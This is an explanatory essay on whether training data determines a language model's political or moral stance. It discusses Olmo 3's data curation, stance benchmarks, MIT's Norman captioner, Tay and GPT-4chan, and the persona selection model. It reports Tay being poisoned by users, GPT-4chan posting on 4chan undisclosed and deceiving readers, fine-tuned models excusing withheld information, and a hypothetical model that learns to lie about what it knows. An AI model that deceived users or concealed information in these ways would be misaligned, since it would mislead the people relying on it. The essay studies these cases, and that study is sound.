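# Does training data alone determine a model's worldview? The Norman experiment, dataset curation and bias amplification

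## The question and the terms it needs

A generative model is a program that produces text or images from patterns it has learned in a large collection of examples, called its training corpus. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the most familiar kind. Nobody writes opinions into them line by line, so when their answers lean one way on politics or religion, people usually blame their training text. The best-known demonstration of this idea is Norman, an image captioner that three MIT researchers trained in 2018 on captions about deaths. Norman then gave grim descriptions of inkblots. Its makers argued that biased data, rather than the algorithm, often causes bias in AI.

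Between a raw corpus and an answer on somebody's screen, though, lie a great many decisions, and only some of them concern the corpus.

### From a web crawl to a sampled answer

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published nearly everything for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 or 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole training process in *Olmo 3*.

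The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and anything not in English, then removed duplicates. This left 9.7 billion documents, fewer than 4% of the original number. A small classifier then scored each one for quality. "Quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation, because the classifier's examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations, plus questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages.

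The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics. They trained many tiny models on different mixes of these topics and chose the mix they predicted would score best on mathematics, code and question answering. This greatly increased the shares of science and software. The share of political writing was also set by this search for better benchmark scores. Pages in the top quality band could appear up to seven times, a practice called upsampling, while low-scoring pages were dropped. The final dataset had 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about three quarters of them from the web. This choosing, filtering and reweighting is called curation. People make the choices, but the choices reach the model as text, so curation counts as part of the data.

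Pretraining comes next and uses over 90% of the computing. The model predicts the next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The team chose the architecture, the size of the adjustments (the learning rate) and when to stop, none of which the training documents specify. They stopped pretraining the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, before it had gone through the full data mix.

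The developers then ran a shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion selected tokens. Well over half of these tokens came from sources the developers label synthetic, including Reddit threads that another company's model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. For the larger model, the team ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of parameters, because the average scored better on mathematics than either run. After a further stage for handling long documents, they had a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

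Post-training makes the assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, it had three parts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model imitated answers to about 2.25 million prompts, many of them written by the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team filtered out reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. They chose among finished candidates partly by what they call vibe tests, which means asking some questions and reading the answers.
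- **Preference training:** the larger model learned from 200,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model wrote its own answers to about 105,000 prompts and received rewards for good ones. Programs checked the mathematics and code. For open conversation, another language model graded the answer.

After the first release, the team also continued the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement run from 750 steps to 2,300 without changing the prompts. The score on their safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6. This is a single run, but the behaviour changed considerably.

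One choice remains even after training ends. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. A setting called temperature, *T*, reshapes the probabilities first:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to "agree" and 40% to "disagree". At a temperature of 0.6, which Ettinger and colleagues used in their evaluations, the split becomes about 66 to 34. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "agree" approaches 100%. The same parameters can therefore produce mixed or uniform answers, depending on the temperature.

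### What "worldview" can mean, and how to measure it

A program that continues text has no obvious counterpart to a person's convictions. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable standard. A model shows political bias if it reliably favours a particular policy however the question is worded, and a political worldview only if its answers are also consistent across related issues. The measurable proxy for a worldview is stance, meaning the views and values that a model's outputs express consistently across wordings of a question.

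Measuring it takes a lot of repetition. Ceron and colleagues collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each they prepared three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They varied the instructions, swapped the order of the answer options, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reused the scheme with 72 versions of each statement, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. They then computed a score for each policy area:

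stance = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼrⱼ

Here *n* is the number of relevant statements the model answered, *aⱼ* records whether agreeing with statement *j* supports the policy (+1) or opposes it (−1), and *rⱼ* is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. A score near either end means steady support or steady opposition. A score near zero can mean either that the model wavered on every statement or that it answered firmly in both directions.

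In the 2024 results, the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was about as consistent across paraphrases as six student volunteers (agreement of 0.89 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Models did much worse on negation, often giving the same verdict on a policy and on its negation. A perfectly consistent respondent would score −1 on this test; the students scored −0.69 and the best models −0.36. Among the statements that passed every test, the larger models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state, and law and order, but had no consistent position on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models had political biases without a consistent worldview. That conclusion relies on European party programmes as the measure of coherence, and a set of views can be coherent without matching any party.

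The stance of a base model is harder still to measure. In the 2024 tests, base models gave no reliable answers. In the later study they gave weaker signals than assistants did, and one of them, Pythia-12B, returned many invalid answers. This is partly because a base model continues documents, and a sentence about taxes could plausibly continue as a manifesto, an angry comment or an exam question. Sampling 30 times may produce 30 different speakers. Post-training narrows the range towards one persona, a consistent speaker with its own traits. Differences between a base model and its assistant version may therefore reflect a change of stance, but they also reflect a large improvement in the ability to fill in a questionnaire.

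The questionnaires also have problems. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which pressed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of the ten models tested in the paper never picked one, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 such non-answers, 95% included a disclaimer about being unable to hold opinions.

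The models did choose when forced to, but small changes in wording changed their answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, shifted its position by more than the distance the quiz's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The researchers then removed the options and asked two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still insisting on a clear position. The usual answer flipped from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B, and none flipped the other way. This pattern looks at least partly like a tendency to disagree in essays, which has more to do with format than politics.

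Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, tied to a particular use, over global ones about what a model believes. They also write of values "manifested in" models, to avoid suggesting that models hold them as people do. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends keeping the quiz because a fixed format makes large comparisons practical and because earlier work found that models lean the same way on different instruments. The two positions differ less than they seem to. In the paraphrase test, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart while their exact positions varied. The quiz can therefore support a claim about rough direction, but it is a poor tool for detecting a modest shift between two versions of a model, which experiments on training data often need to do.

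Agree-or-disagree questions can also miss a slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about opposing subjects. Asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique. Asked to attack Islam, it declined and offered something narrower. Neither reply has to state an opinion, so a left-right score would show little of this difference. Phan and colleagues also distinguish stance from bias. Someone who dislikes all animals equally, for example, has a strong view about cats but no bias against them. Their method relies on another language model to judge what counts as even treatment, although the ranking of models held up when they changed the judge.

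### Three claims and a table

"Training data determines a model's worldview" can mean that data affects the worldview, that data affects it more than anything else does, or that data alone is enough to produce it. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, and each needs its own test.

Showing that training data affects a model's stances is the easy part. It requires only one clear, repeatable difference in stance between models trained in the same way on different corpora.

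Testing whether data is sufficient requires the reverse experiment, which keeps the data fixed and varies everything else. Data can't be sufficient in the literal sense, because a corpus needs some procedure to turn it into a model. The version worth testing is that any sensible procedure would produce the same stance from the same data. One repeatable shift in stance would refute this claim, while finding no shift would support it only for the procedures tested.

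To rank data against everything else that shapes a model, researchers have to vary both the data and the other factors, then compare the sizes of the effects on a common scale. This comparison is the easiest step to bias by accident. For example, replacing an entire corpus while barely changing the learning rate would make data rank higher because of how the experiment was designed.

The two-by-two table below separates the claims. Its figures are invented stance scores for a single policy, on a scale from −1 to 1.

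| | Training procedure 1 | Training procedure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Corpus B | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Each column shows the effect of changing the data, which is 0.6 under procedure 1 and 0.2 under procedure 2. Each row shows the effect of changing the procedure, which is 0.5 with corpus A and 0.1 with corpus B. In this example, data has the larger average effect (0.4, against 0.3 for procedure) but does not determine the result alone. A team that had filled in every cell except corpus A with procedure 1 would report an effect of 0.2 for data and 0.1 for procedure. A team missing only corpus B with procedure 1 would report 0.2 for data and 0.5 for procedure. When the effect of a corpus depends this much on the procedure, no single number gives the share due to data.

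A real table needs several runs per cell, because chance also affects results. The two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 that differed in their random seed scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the same group of mathematics tests. Filling a table is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their larger model at about $2.75 million, so four cells at that scale would cost about $11 million before any repeats. Researchers with less to spend have to use small models, or start from a finished base model and vary only the later training stages.

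That second shortcut raises the question of whether "training data" in the table includes post-training. For Olmo 3, the data look considerably different depending on the answer. In the later of their two studies, Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples of the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the pretraining mix and by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning examples, although a smaller share of those examples was political. Across eight policy areas, the stance of the data correlated strongly with the stance of the model at each stage (0.92 for the base model and the pretraining mix, 0.96 after fine-tuning). Ceron and colleagues call this link associative. The corpora all lean in the same directions, so the correlation doesn't establish which text influenced the model, or whether changing that text would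 change the model.

Rewards are harder to classify than examples. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, by reinforcement learning on roughly 1,000 prompts, with no sample answers to imitate. A judge model scored each reply for balance and helpfulness, and those scores steered the training. The share of even-handed framing on their measure rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. One can call the prompts and scores data, since the model learned from them, but one can equally say that the preference for balance came from the judge's instructions and the reward formula, which are parts of the procedure.

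The narrow definition counts only the pretraining corpus as training data. Under that definition, this experiment changed the model without changing the data, which is evidence against the claim that data alone determines a model's worldview. Under the broad definition, the experiment did change the data, so the result is evidence that data makes a difference.

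## The Norman experiment and similar demonstrations

Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab launched Norman's website on April 1, 2018. Norman is a program that writes a sentence describing a picture, and they named it after the killer in Alfred Hitchcock's film *Psycho*. The launch text was an April Fools' joke. According to Live Science's *Meet 'Norman,' the Darkest, Most Disturbed AI the World Has Ever Seen*, the team diagnosed "chronic hallucinatory disorder" and blamed "something fundamentally evil in Norman's architecture" that made retraining impossible. Their serious argument was that the data was to blame.

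The captioner itself was real. On the project's page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team say they trained it on captions from a Reddit forum dedicated to documenting death. They compared it with a standard captioner trained on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The website showed ten inkblots with a caption from each system. Five of the pairs were:

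| Standard captioner | Norman |
|---|---|
| "a group of birds sitting on top of a tree branch" | "a man is electrocuted and catches to death" |
| "a black and white photo of a small bird" | "man gets pulled into dough machine" |
| "a person is holding an umbrella in the air" | "man is shot dead in front of his screaming wife" |
| "an airplane flying through the air with smoke coming from it" | "man is shot dumped from car" |
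| "a close up of a wedding cake on a table" | "man killed by speeding driver" |

The team concluded on the project page that training data "can significantly influence" an algorithm's behaviour, and that when people call an algorithm biased, "the culprit is often not the algorithm itself, but the biased data". Rahwan went further in the BBC's *Are you scared yet?*, saying that "data matters more than the algorithm". The article described the experiment as a test of what such data would do to an AI's "world view". Yanardag, whom Güner (2018) quotes in *The first psycho AI in the world*, called data "a determinant" of behaviour, which could mean one factor among several. Discover's *'Psychopath AI' Offers A Cautionary Tale for Technologists* compared an untrained AI to a blank slate and concluded that training matters most. People were using the same ten pairs of captions to argue that data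 affects a model, that it matters more than the algorithm, and that it accounts for nearly everything.

### Captions without pictures

Accounts of Norman's training set conflict. The BBC reported that the software "was shown images of people dying". Kessler (2018), in *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman*, wrote of a continuous stream of grisly images. Even MIT News, summarising the BBC's story, said that the researchers had used gruesome images, and Stokel-Walker (2025) repeated this version in *How does the Rorschach inkblot test work?*

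The researchers gave a different account. In an email that McDonald (2018) quotes in *MIT Scientists Create Psychopath Artificial Intelligence By Having It Read Reddit Captions*, they wrote that they "only utilized captions of the images", because of ethical and technical concerns and the graphic content of the videos. According to a project note that the Association of American Universities reproduced in *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI*, the captions "are later matched with randomly generated inkblots". The researchers' account is more credible because they built the system and told several journalists the same thing.

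Norman's captions about death came without their pictures, so Norman could not have learned from them what a shooting or a fall looks like. A typical captioner has an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language decoder, which writes the caption word by word using those numbers and the words it has already produced. Training normally requires pictures paired with their captions. It adjusts the parameters so that each caption becomes more probable given its own picture, which is how the captioner learns which shapes go with the word "umbrella".

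The project's note is ambiguous about how Norman was trained. The team may have paired the death captions with random inkblots, so that Norman was trained on the same kind of picture it was later tested on. Or they may have trained the decoder on text alone and introduced the inkblots only for the test. Either way, the connection between a particular inkblot and a particular death was arbitrary. The standard captioner was trained on photographs with matching descriptions, so the two systems differed in more than how gloomy their training text was.

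The MIT Media Lab page says that "the same method" can see very different things in an image. This claim is hard to assess because the page describes the comparison system only as "a standard image-captioning neural network" and doesn't specify whether Norman and the comparison system shared an architecture, an image encoder or any training settings.

The team appears never to have published a technical paper, which could have settled these points. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's list of Rahwan's publications, *Iyad Rahwan*, has eleven journal articles and six conference papers for 2018, none about Norman. The public record seems to consist of web pages, the ten pairs of captions and emails to journalists. It does not include code, measurements or the number of training captions. It also does not show whether the team tried only these ten inkblots or chose the ten with the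 most striking results.

### What the inkblots can show

A captioner that has learned only phrases about death has nothing else to offer. A little probability theory makes the point more precise. Write *x* for the picture and *w* for a caption. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | x) = P(x | w) · P(w) / P(x)

Here P(w) is how common a caption like *w* is in the training corpus, and P(x | w) is how well the picture fits that caption. An inkblot fits "a man is shot dead" and "man killed by speeding driver" about equally poorly. If P(x | w) is roughly the same for every caption, it cancels out, leaving P(w | x) ≈ P(w). The captioner then produces a caption typical of its corpus, whatever the blot looks like.

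This is an idealisation, because real captioners estimate P(w | x) directly and can behave erratically on pictures unlike those in their training data. It still fits the published captions quite well. Seven of the standard captioner's ten descriptions begin with "a black and white photo of", "a close up of" or "a couple of people", and it gave two different blots the same sentence about a couple of people standing next to each other. It described another blot as a black and white photo of a red and white umbrella. Nine of Norman's ten captions are about a man. Both systems seem to have fallen back on stock phrases, and those in Norman's corpus were about murders and accidents.

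An anonymous Reddit user made a similar objection in 2018, in a comment preserved in the AI Incident Database under *Norman Bates-a 'psychopath' AI created by MIT-was trained by studying reddit posts* (2018). The user argued that showing such a network an inkblot is no different from feeding it static, and amounts to picking a random string of text from the forum. This is a little too strong, because nobody is likely to have written "a man is electrocuted and catches to death", so Norman was probably recombining phrases and not just copying them. The captions also vary from blot to blot, which may mean that the picture had some influence, or only that the team sampled the words at random. But the commenter assumed that Norman had trained on the forum's images, and the objection is stronger without them.

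The MIT team told CNNMoney that Norman "sees death in whatever image it looks at" (*MIT scientists created an AI-powered 'psychopath' named Norman*, 2018). If that is literally true, Norman would also have described a death when shown a photograph of a birthday party. It would pass a test of consistency, but only because it could not give any other kind of answer. This is a weaker result than a consistent stance in a chatbot, which was trained on arguments from many sides of a question and could easily produce any of them.

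Inkblots also have no correct caption, so the team couldn't count errors. "A close up of a wedding cake" is no more accurate than "man killed by speeding driver", and the standard captioner looks healthy mainly because its captions are pleasant. With ordinary photographs, the team could have counted how often each system described a death that wasn't there. People usually see a bat, butterfly or moth in the first of the original Rorschach cards, according to Stokel-Walker, but randomly generated blots don't have common answers like these.

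More capable models don't make the Rorschach test much more informative. *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* (Csigó and Cserey, 2026) tested three chatbots that accept images, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on all ten standard cards. GPT-4o gave usable answers to the standard question, "What might it be?", but the other two had to be told to respond as a human test-taker. Grok 3 then produced a false childhood memory of splashing paint on paper at school. Most answers from GPT-4o (13 of 15) and Grok 3 (9 of 10) interpreted the whole blot, while most of Gemini's (16 of 20) interpreted a detail.

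Csigó and Cserey attribute such patterns to associations in the training data, formatting habits and the companies' safety policies, and warn against treating them as evidence of an "inner world". They ran the test only once per model, and Stokel-Walker got different answers from ChatGPT when showing it the same blot twice. The training data probably also included descriptions of the cards, and GPT-4o's output mentioned familiarity with the test.

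Even with a better test, Norman could not have supported Rahwan's ranking of data above the algorithm, because the team never varied the algorithm while holding the data fixed. At best, the two captioners differed only in their training data. If their architectures or settings also differed, the effects of data and procedure are mixed together. The team could have trained a second architecture on the same death captions, but it would almost certainly have produced deaths too. A corpus this uniform leaves any sensible procedure little room to make a difference, so even that comparison would have been a poor test of whether the algorithm matters.

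The word "often" in the team's conclusion is a separate problem, because a single system built to be extreme cannot show how often biased data explains the biased systems people actually use. In the same BBC article, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson offered another explanation, suggesting that sexist AI could be partly due to who programs the machines. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument of Sara Hooker, who doubts that repairing data is enough. Such repairs require developers to know in advance which sensitive attributes cause harm and to label them completely, which is rarely possible. Hooker wants scrutiny of architectures and design decisions as well.

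### The plan to retrain Norman

In an email to Motherboard, published in *We Asked MIT Researchers Why They Made a 'Psychotic AI'* (2018), the team wrote that enough positive material could technically rehabilitate Norman, despite the launch joke that it was untreatable. A member of the public had already emailed Norman, urging it to break its chains and find love and forgiveness.

The website invited visitors to submit their own descriptions of inkblots. CNNMoney reported more than 170,000 responses, most of them from the week after the BBC's story. The count had passed 200,000 by the time Digital Trends published *MIT trained an A.I. using morbid Reddit captions*.

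The team's plans for these answers are less clear. They told Motherboard that they hoped to find out whether they could retrain Norman on them, but told Digital Trends that they wanted to sort the responses into clusters to see whether some groups of people read inkblots unusually. Discover reported that the survey results were already going into Norman's database. No report of a retrained Norman seems to have followed, and the MIT Media Lab now lists the project under *Archived projects*.

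The missing retraining result would have been useful, but only to a limited extent. Visitors were taking the same inkblot test as Norman, so retraining on their answers would have trained it on the test itself. A cheerful caption afterwards would have shown that new data can change a captioner's output, but separate tests on the retrained model would have been needed to show whether the influence of the old material was gone.

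### Tay and GPT-4chan

The Norman team told Motherboard that they designed their project with Tay in mind. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in 2016. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how it imitated the casual speech of a young person and learned from its conversations with users. People soon set out to corrupt it. Tay began defending white supremacists and calling for genocide, according to the BBC, and Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours.

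Tay is better evidence than Norman about the real world, because nobody at Microsoft wanted this result. The harmful data also came from strangers after release, so inspecting the original training corpus would not have revealed the problem. This makes Tay an early, crude case of data poisoning, in which someone places material in a model's training data to change the model.

Tay is weaker evidence that data is to blame rather than the algorithm. Microsoft chose to let the bot learn from anyone who wrote to it, and that choice is part of the training procedure. If the company had fixed the parameters before release, the same tweets could not have taught the model anything lasting. There was also no second bot for comparison.

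It's also unclear how much Tay's parameters changed as it talked with users. A chatbot can repeat a slogan because training has made the slogan more probable, because the slogan appears earlier in the conversation, or because it has a function for repeating what users type. Only the first, a lasting change in the parameters, would count as an effect of training data. CNNMoney wrote that Tay "picked up language from users", which fits all three explanations.

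GPT-4chan, from June 2022, has a clearer design. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case an existing collection of millions of posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which is notorious for racist and extremist content. The sample outputs he showed included political opinions, conspiracy theories, jokes, insults and threats.

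Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that it was a program, and most users didn't realise. Some praised its humour and agreed with it, while others called it ignorant and inconsistent. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which restricted access and then disabled it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the deployment.

GPT-J was public, so anyone could compare the model before and after it was trained on the 4chan posts, with the architecture unchanged. It had already been trained on a wide range of text and could write about almost anything, whereas Norman could only produce captions like those it was trained on. The change in what GPT-J tended to write is therefore more informative about the effect of data than Norman's captions are.

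The design also gives a reason to doubt that data alone is responsible. GPT-4chan's fluent English came largely from GPT-J's original corpus, while its manner came from the posts Kilcher added at the end. If he had instead scattered those posts through the original corpus and trained a new model from scratch, the training text would have been the same, but the model would probably have written like a /pol/ user only when the context called for it. If so, the result depends partly on the order of the documents, which is a training choice rather than part of their content.

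The public trial on /pol/ shows that GPT-4chan could pass as a user there, but it tested only the model's style. A forum contains arguments as well as slogans, so a model that imitates it well should be able to imitate several people who disagree. Testing GPT-4chan for a stance would require asking it the same questions in different wordings and comparing its answers with GPT-J's.

Recent similar work looks at more than shocking samples. *Follow the Norm* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned on norm-breaking material justify harmful actions with self-interested reasons. The study's human coders traced the wording of these justifications to the training data. The models used respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to excuse withholding information.

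The study also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Some prompts suppressed the self-interested reasoning and others brought it out. The fine-tuning data had clearly affected the models, but whether a user would see the effect depended partly on the system prompt, which was written after training.

### What an extreme example can establish

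Norman is a counterexample to the assumption, which some people make, that a program without opinions in its code must give neutral answers. Its makers wrote no instruction to mention death, yet every caption they published describes a killing, an accident or a fall. On his website, in *Norman* (2018), Rahwan says the project aimed to raise public awareness of the power of data. It succeeded by that standard, so it matters less that there is little technical detail.

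Extreme examples are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect. Norman's corpus was entirely about death, whereas the disputed material in a chatbot's corpus may be a fraction of a percent. The ten captions don't show what would happen if such material made up 10% or 0.1% of the corpus. The effect might shrink in proportion, disappear below some threshold, or stay surprisingly large.

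A more informative version of the Norman experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take a single architecture and a fixed set of ordinary photographs, replace 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the captions with false ones about deaths, and train several captioners at each level from different random seeds. They would then measure how often each captioner generates a caption about a death for new photographs that show none. Repeating the series with a second architecture or a different learning rate would also test the effect of the algorithm.

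## What theory says training data can and cannot fix

Norman's ten captions could not show that data matters more than the algorithm. The loss function that developers minimise when training a language model provides a much better argument for that view. This argument is strong for pretraining on subjects that the corpus covers thoroughly, and weaker elsewhere.

### The case for data

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual continuation shrinks. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from and *q* is the model's distribution, then

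L(q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose 70% of writers end a sentence about a tax with "fair" and 30% end it with "unfair". A model that gives those probabilities has a loss of 0.88 bits, the entropy of that split. A model that exaggerates the majority to 90% has a loss of 1.10 bits, and one that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1.00 bits. Training therefore pushes the second and third models towards 70% and 30%.

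The formula contains no term for the number of layers or the learning rate. Given unlimited data, enough parameters and a procedure that finds the minimum, any architecture learns the same distribution. If that distribution leans one way on taxes, the lean comes from the people who wrote the training data.

James Betker saw something like this in practice during almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023) wrote that nearly every model with enough parameters and training time "converges to the same point" on a given dataset. Large image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from transformers. Models that generate an image piece by piece matched models that start with noise and gradually remove it. Betker concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that everything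 else is a means of fitting the dataset efficiently.

This is useful testimony from someone who had trained far more models than most researchers, but the essay is a few paragraphs long and includes no measurements. Betker's conditions also matter, because a developer with a budget stops training early, as the Olmo 3 team did, and two generators may produce the same kind of wedding photograph but differ on a scene that was rare in their training data. Betker stretches the claim furthest in saying that names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets, since those products have also been through post-training.

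One commenter on *The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued that a model trained on the writings of an alien civilisation would have a lot in common with today's models. Both would write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired, and both would start each session with no memory of the last. Another commenter accepted those two points but replied that a model trained on English web pages can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, while a model trained on the writings of Klingons, the aliens in *Star Trek*, could not. Both commenters are probably right, but predicting how a person would respond to a moral dilemma is much closer to what people mean by a worldview.

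### Where the corpus leaves a choice

The loss is an average over everything in the corpus, so common contexts count for much more than rare ones. If *c* is the text so far, the model's avoidable loss is

Σ_c p(c) · D(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))

Suppose one kind of question makes up one millionth of the corpus. A model could be badly wrong about it, with a divergence of 5 bits, and its average loss would rise by only 0.000005 bits. Training does very little to correct an error that adds so little to the loss. When a context never occurs in the corpus, p(c) is zero and no answer the model gives adds to the loss. For example, a corpus that ends in June contains no opinions about a law first proposed in July, but users will still ask about it.

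The model then has to extrapolate, and the corpus may support several extrapolations equally well. For example, a tiny model might score how strongly a document supports a policy by adding a weight *w₁* if the document is in formal prose and *w₂* if it cites evidence. If every supporting document in the corpus has both features and should score 1, and every other document has neither and should score 0, then any weights with *w₁* + *w₂* = 1 fit the corpus perfectly.

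Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, reaches (0.5, 0.5) if the weights for formality and evidence both start at zero. If they start at (1, 0), the error is already zero and nothing changes. The first model scores a formal document that cites no evidence 0.5, and the second scores it 1. Training on a thousand more documents in which the two features occur together would not settle the disagreement, but training on one document with only one of the features would.

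Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favor some models over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. If the training data leaves ten yes-or-no questions unanswered, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and averaged over all of them, every learning algorithm gets five questions right. An algorithm can do better only if its inductive bias happens to suit the world.

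The theorems establish that something besides the data has to fill the gaps, but it takes experiments to find out how much two realistic training procedures differ in how they fill them. Real opinions come in patterns, so the 1,024 possibilities are not equally likely, and most sensible procedures may extrapolate in similar ways. If they do, Betker could still be nearly right.

A model could learn to imitate different characters from the same training answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) imagine developers training a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate someone who knows the results and lies about them, or it might switch, for that topic only, to imitating someone whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both fit the training examples, but the lying character seems more likely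 to lie about something else.

The formula also leaves out the order of the documents. Order wouldn't matter at the exact minimum, but real training stops short of that. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that the same training text produced different value priorities depending on when the model saw it. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay critical of Anthropic's approach, illustrates why early data can have such an influence by comparing a model to a market in which traders bet on the next word. By the end of pretraining, the traders who predict human writing well hold most of the money. A few examples of helpful conversation then move money among traders who are already rich, and strategies that went broke earlier have little chance. In this way, the data from one stage becomes part of the inductive bias of the next.

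Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the argument because it replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model *q*. If *r* is the reward and β is the size of the charge, the best possible result is

π(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and a judge awards one point to B and none to A. With β at 1, B's share rises to 54%. It rises to 76% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. The corpus and the judge are the same in all three cases, and β is a number that the developers choose.

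### One corpus, many authors

More basically, a model can't absorb the worldview of a large corpus, because a large corpus doesn't have one. It contains manifestos from rival parties and hostile replies to them. A model that matched the data perfectly would learn how often each view appears and who tends to express it.

Suppose 70% of the authors who discuss some policy hold view A and 30% hold view B. A user's prompt contains a phrase that is four times as common among B's authors. By Bayes' rule,

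P(B | phrase) = (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 63%

The minority view now makes up about 63% of the answers, although neither the model nor the corpus has changed. If the prompt contains a second phrase of the same kind, and the two occur independently within each group, B's share rises to about 87%. This model has no single stance on the policy. It would fail the tests for consistency across wordings because it had learned the data so well.

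*On AI scaling* considers a dataset of chess moves by both strong and weak players. Developers can curate it by keeping only the strong players' moves. With a language model, a prompt that asks for high quality can sometimes get a similar result, because the model has learned to imitate the different kinds of writing in its corpus. Likewise, a model trained only on one side's opinions can give similar answers to a model trained on both sides and asked for that side's view. The two models differ when a user asks for the other side's view, because the first had none of that side's documents to learn from.

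### The persona selection model

A base model mimics the author of whatever text it receives. The persona selection model is an account of how such a model becomes a chatbot that plays one "character", as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* calls it.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text. That year, the pseudonymous writer janus described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) applied this view to the assistant, a character developers had to invent and whose personality they left largely unspecified.

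According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. Minder and colleagues point out that someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona, because the same values shape both styles.

Post-training then counts as evidence about which persona the assistant is. For training prompts *x* and answers *y*, the idea in symbols is

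P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, persona)

Each training example raises the probability of personas who would have answered that way. For instance, Marks and colleagues cite a model that other researchers had trained to use archaic names for birds, which then claimed that the United States had 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, when the claim was true, so the names were also evidence about when the speaker lived.

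If this is right, the pretraining corpus determines which characters a model can adopt and how likely each one is at first, and post-training changes those odds. Two companies could start from the same base model and end up with assistants that have different values, each resembling characters in the corpus. Curation would still be powerful, because it can make good characters more common before post-training begins. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably, since existing stories include harmful ones such as the Terminator and HAL 9000.

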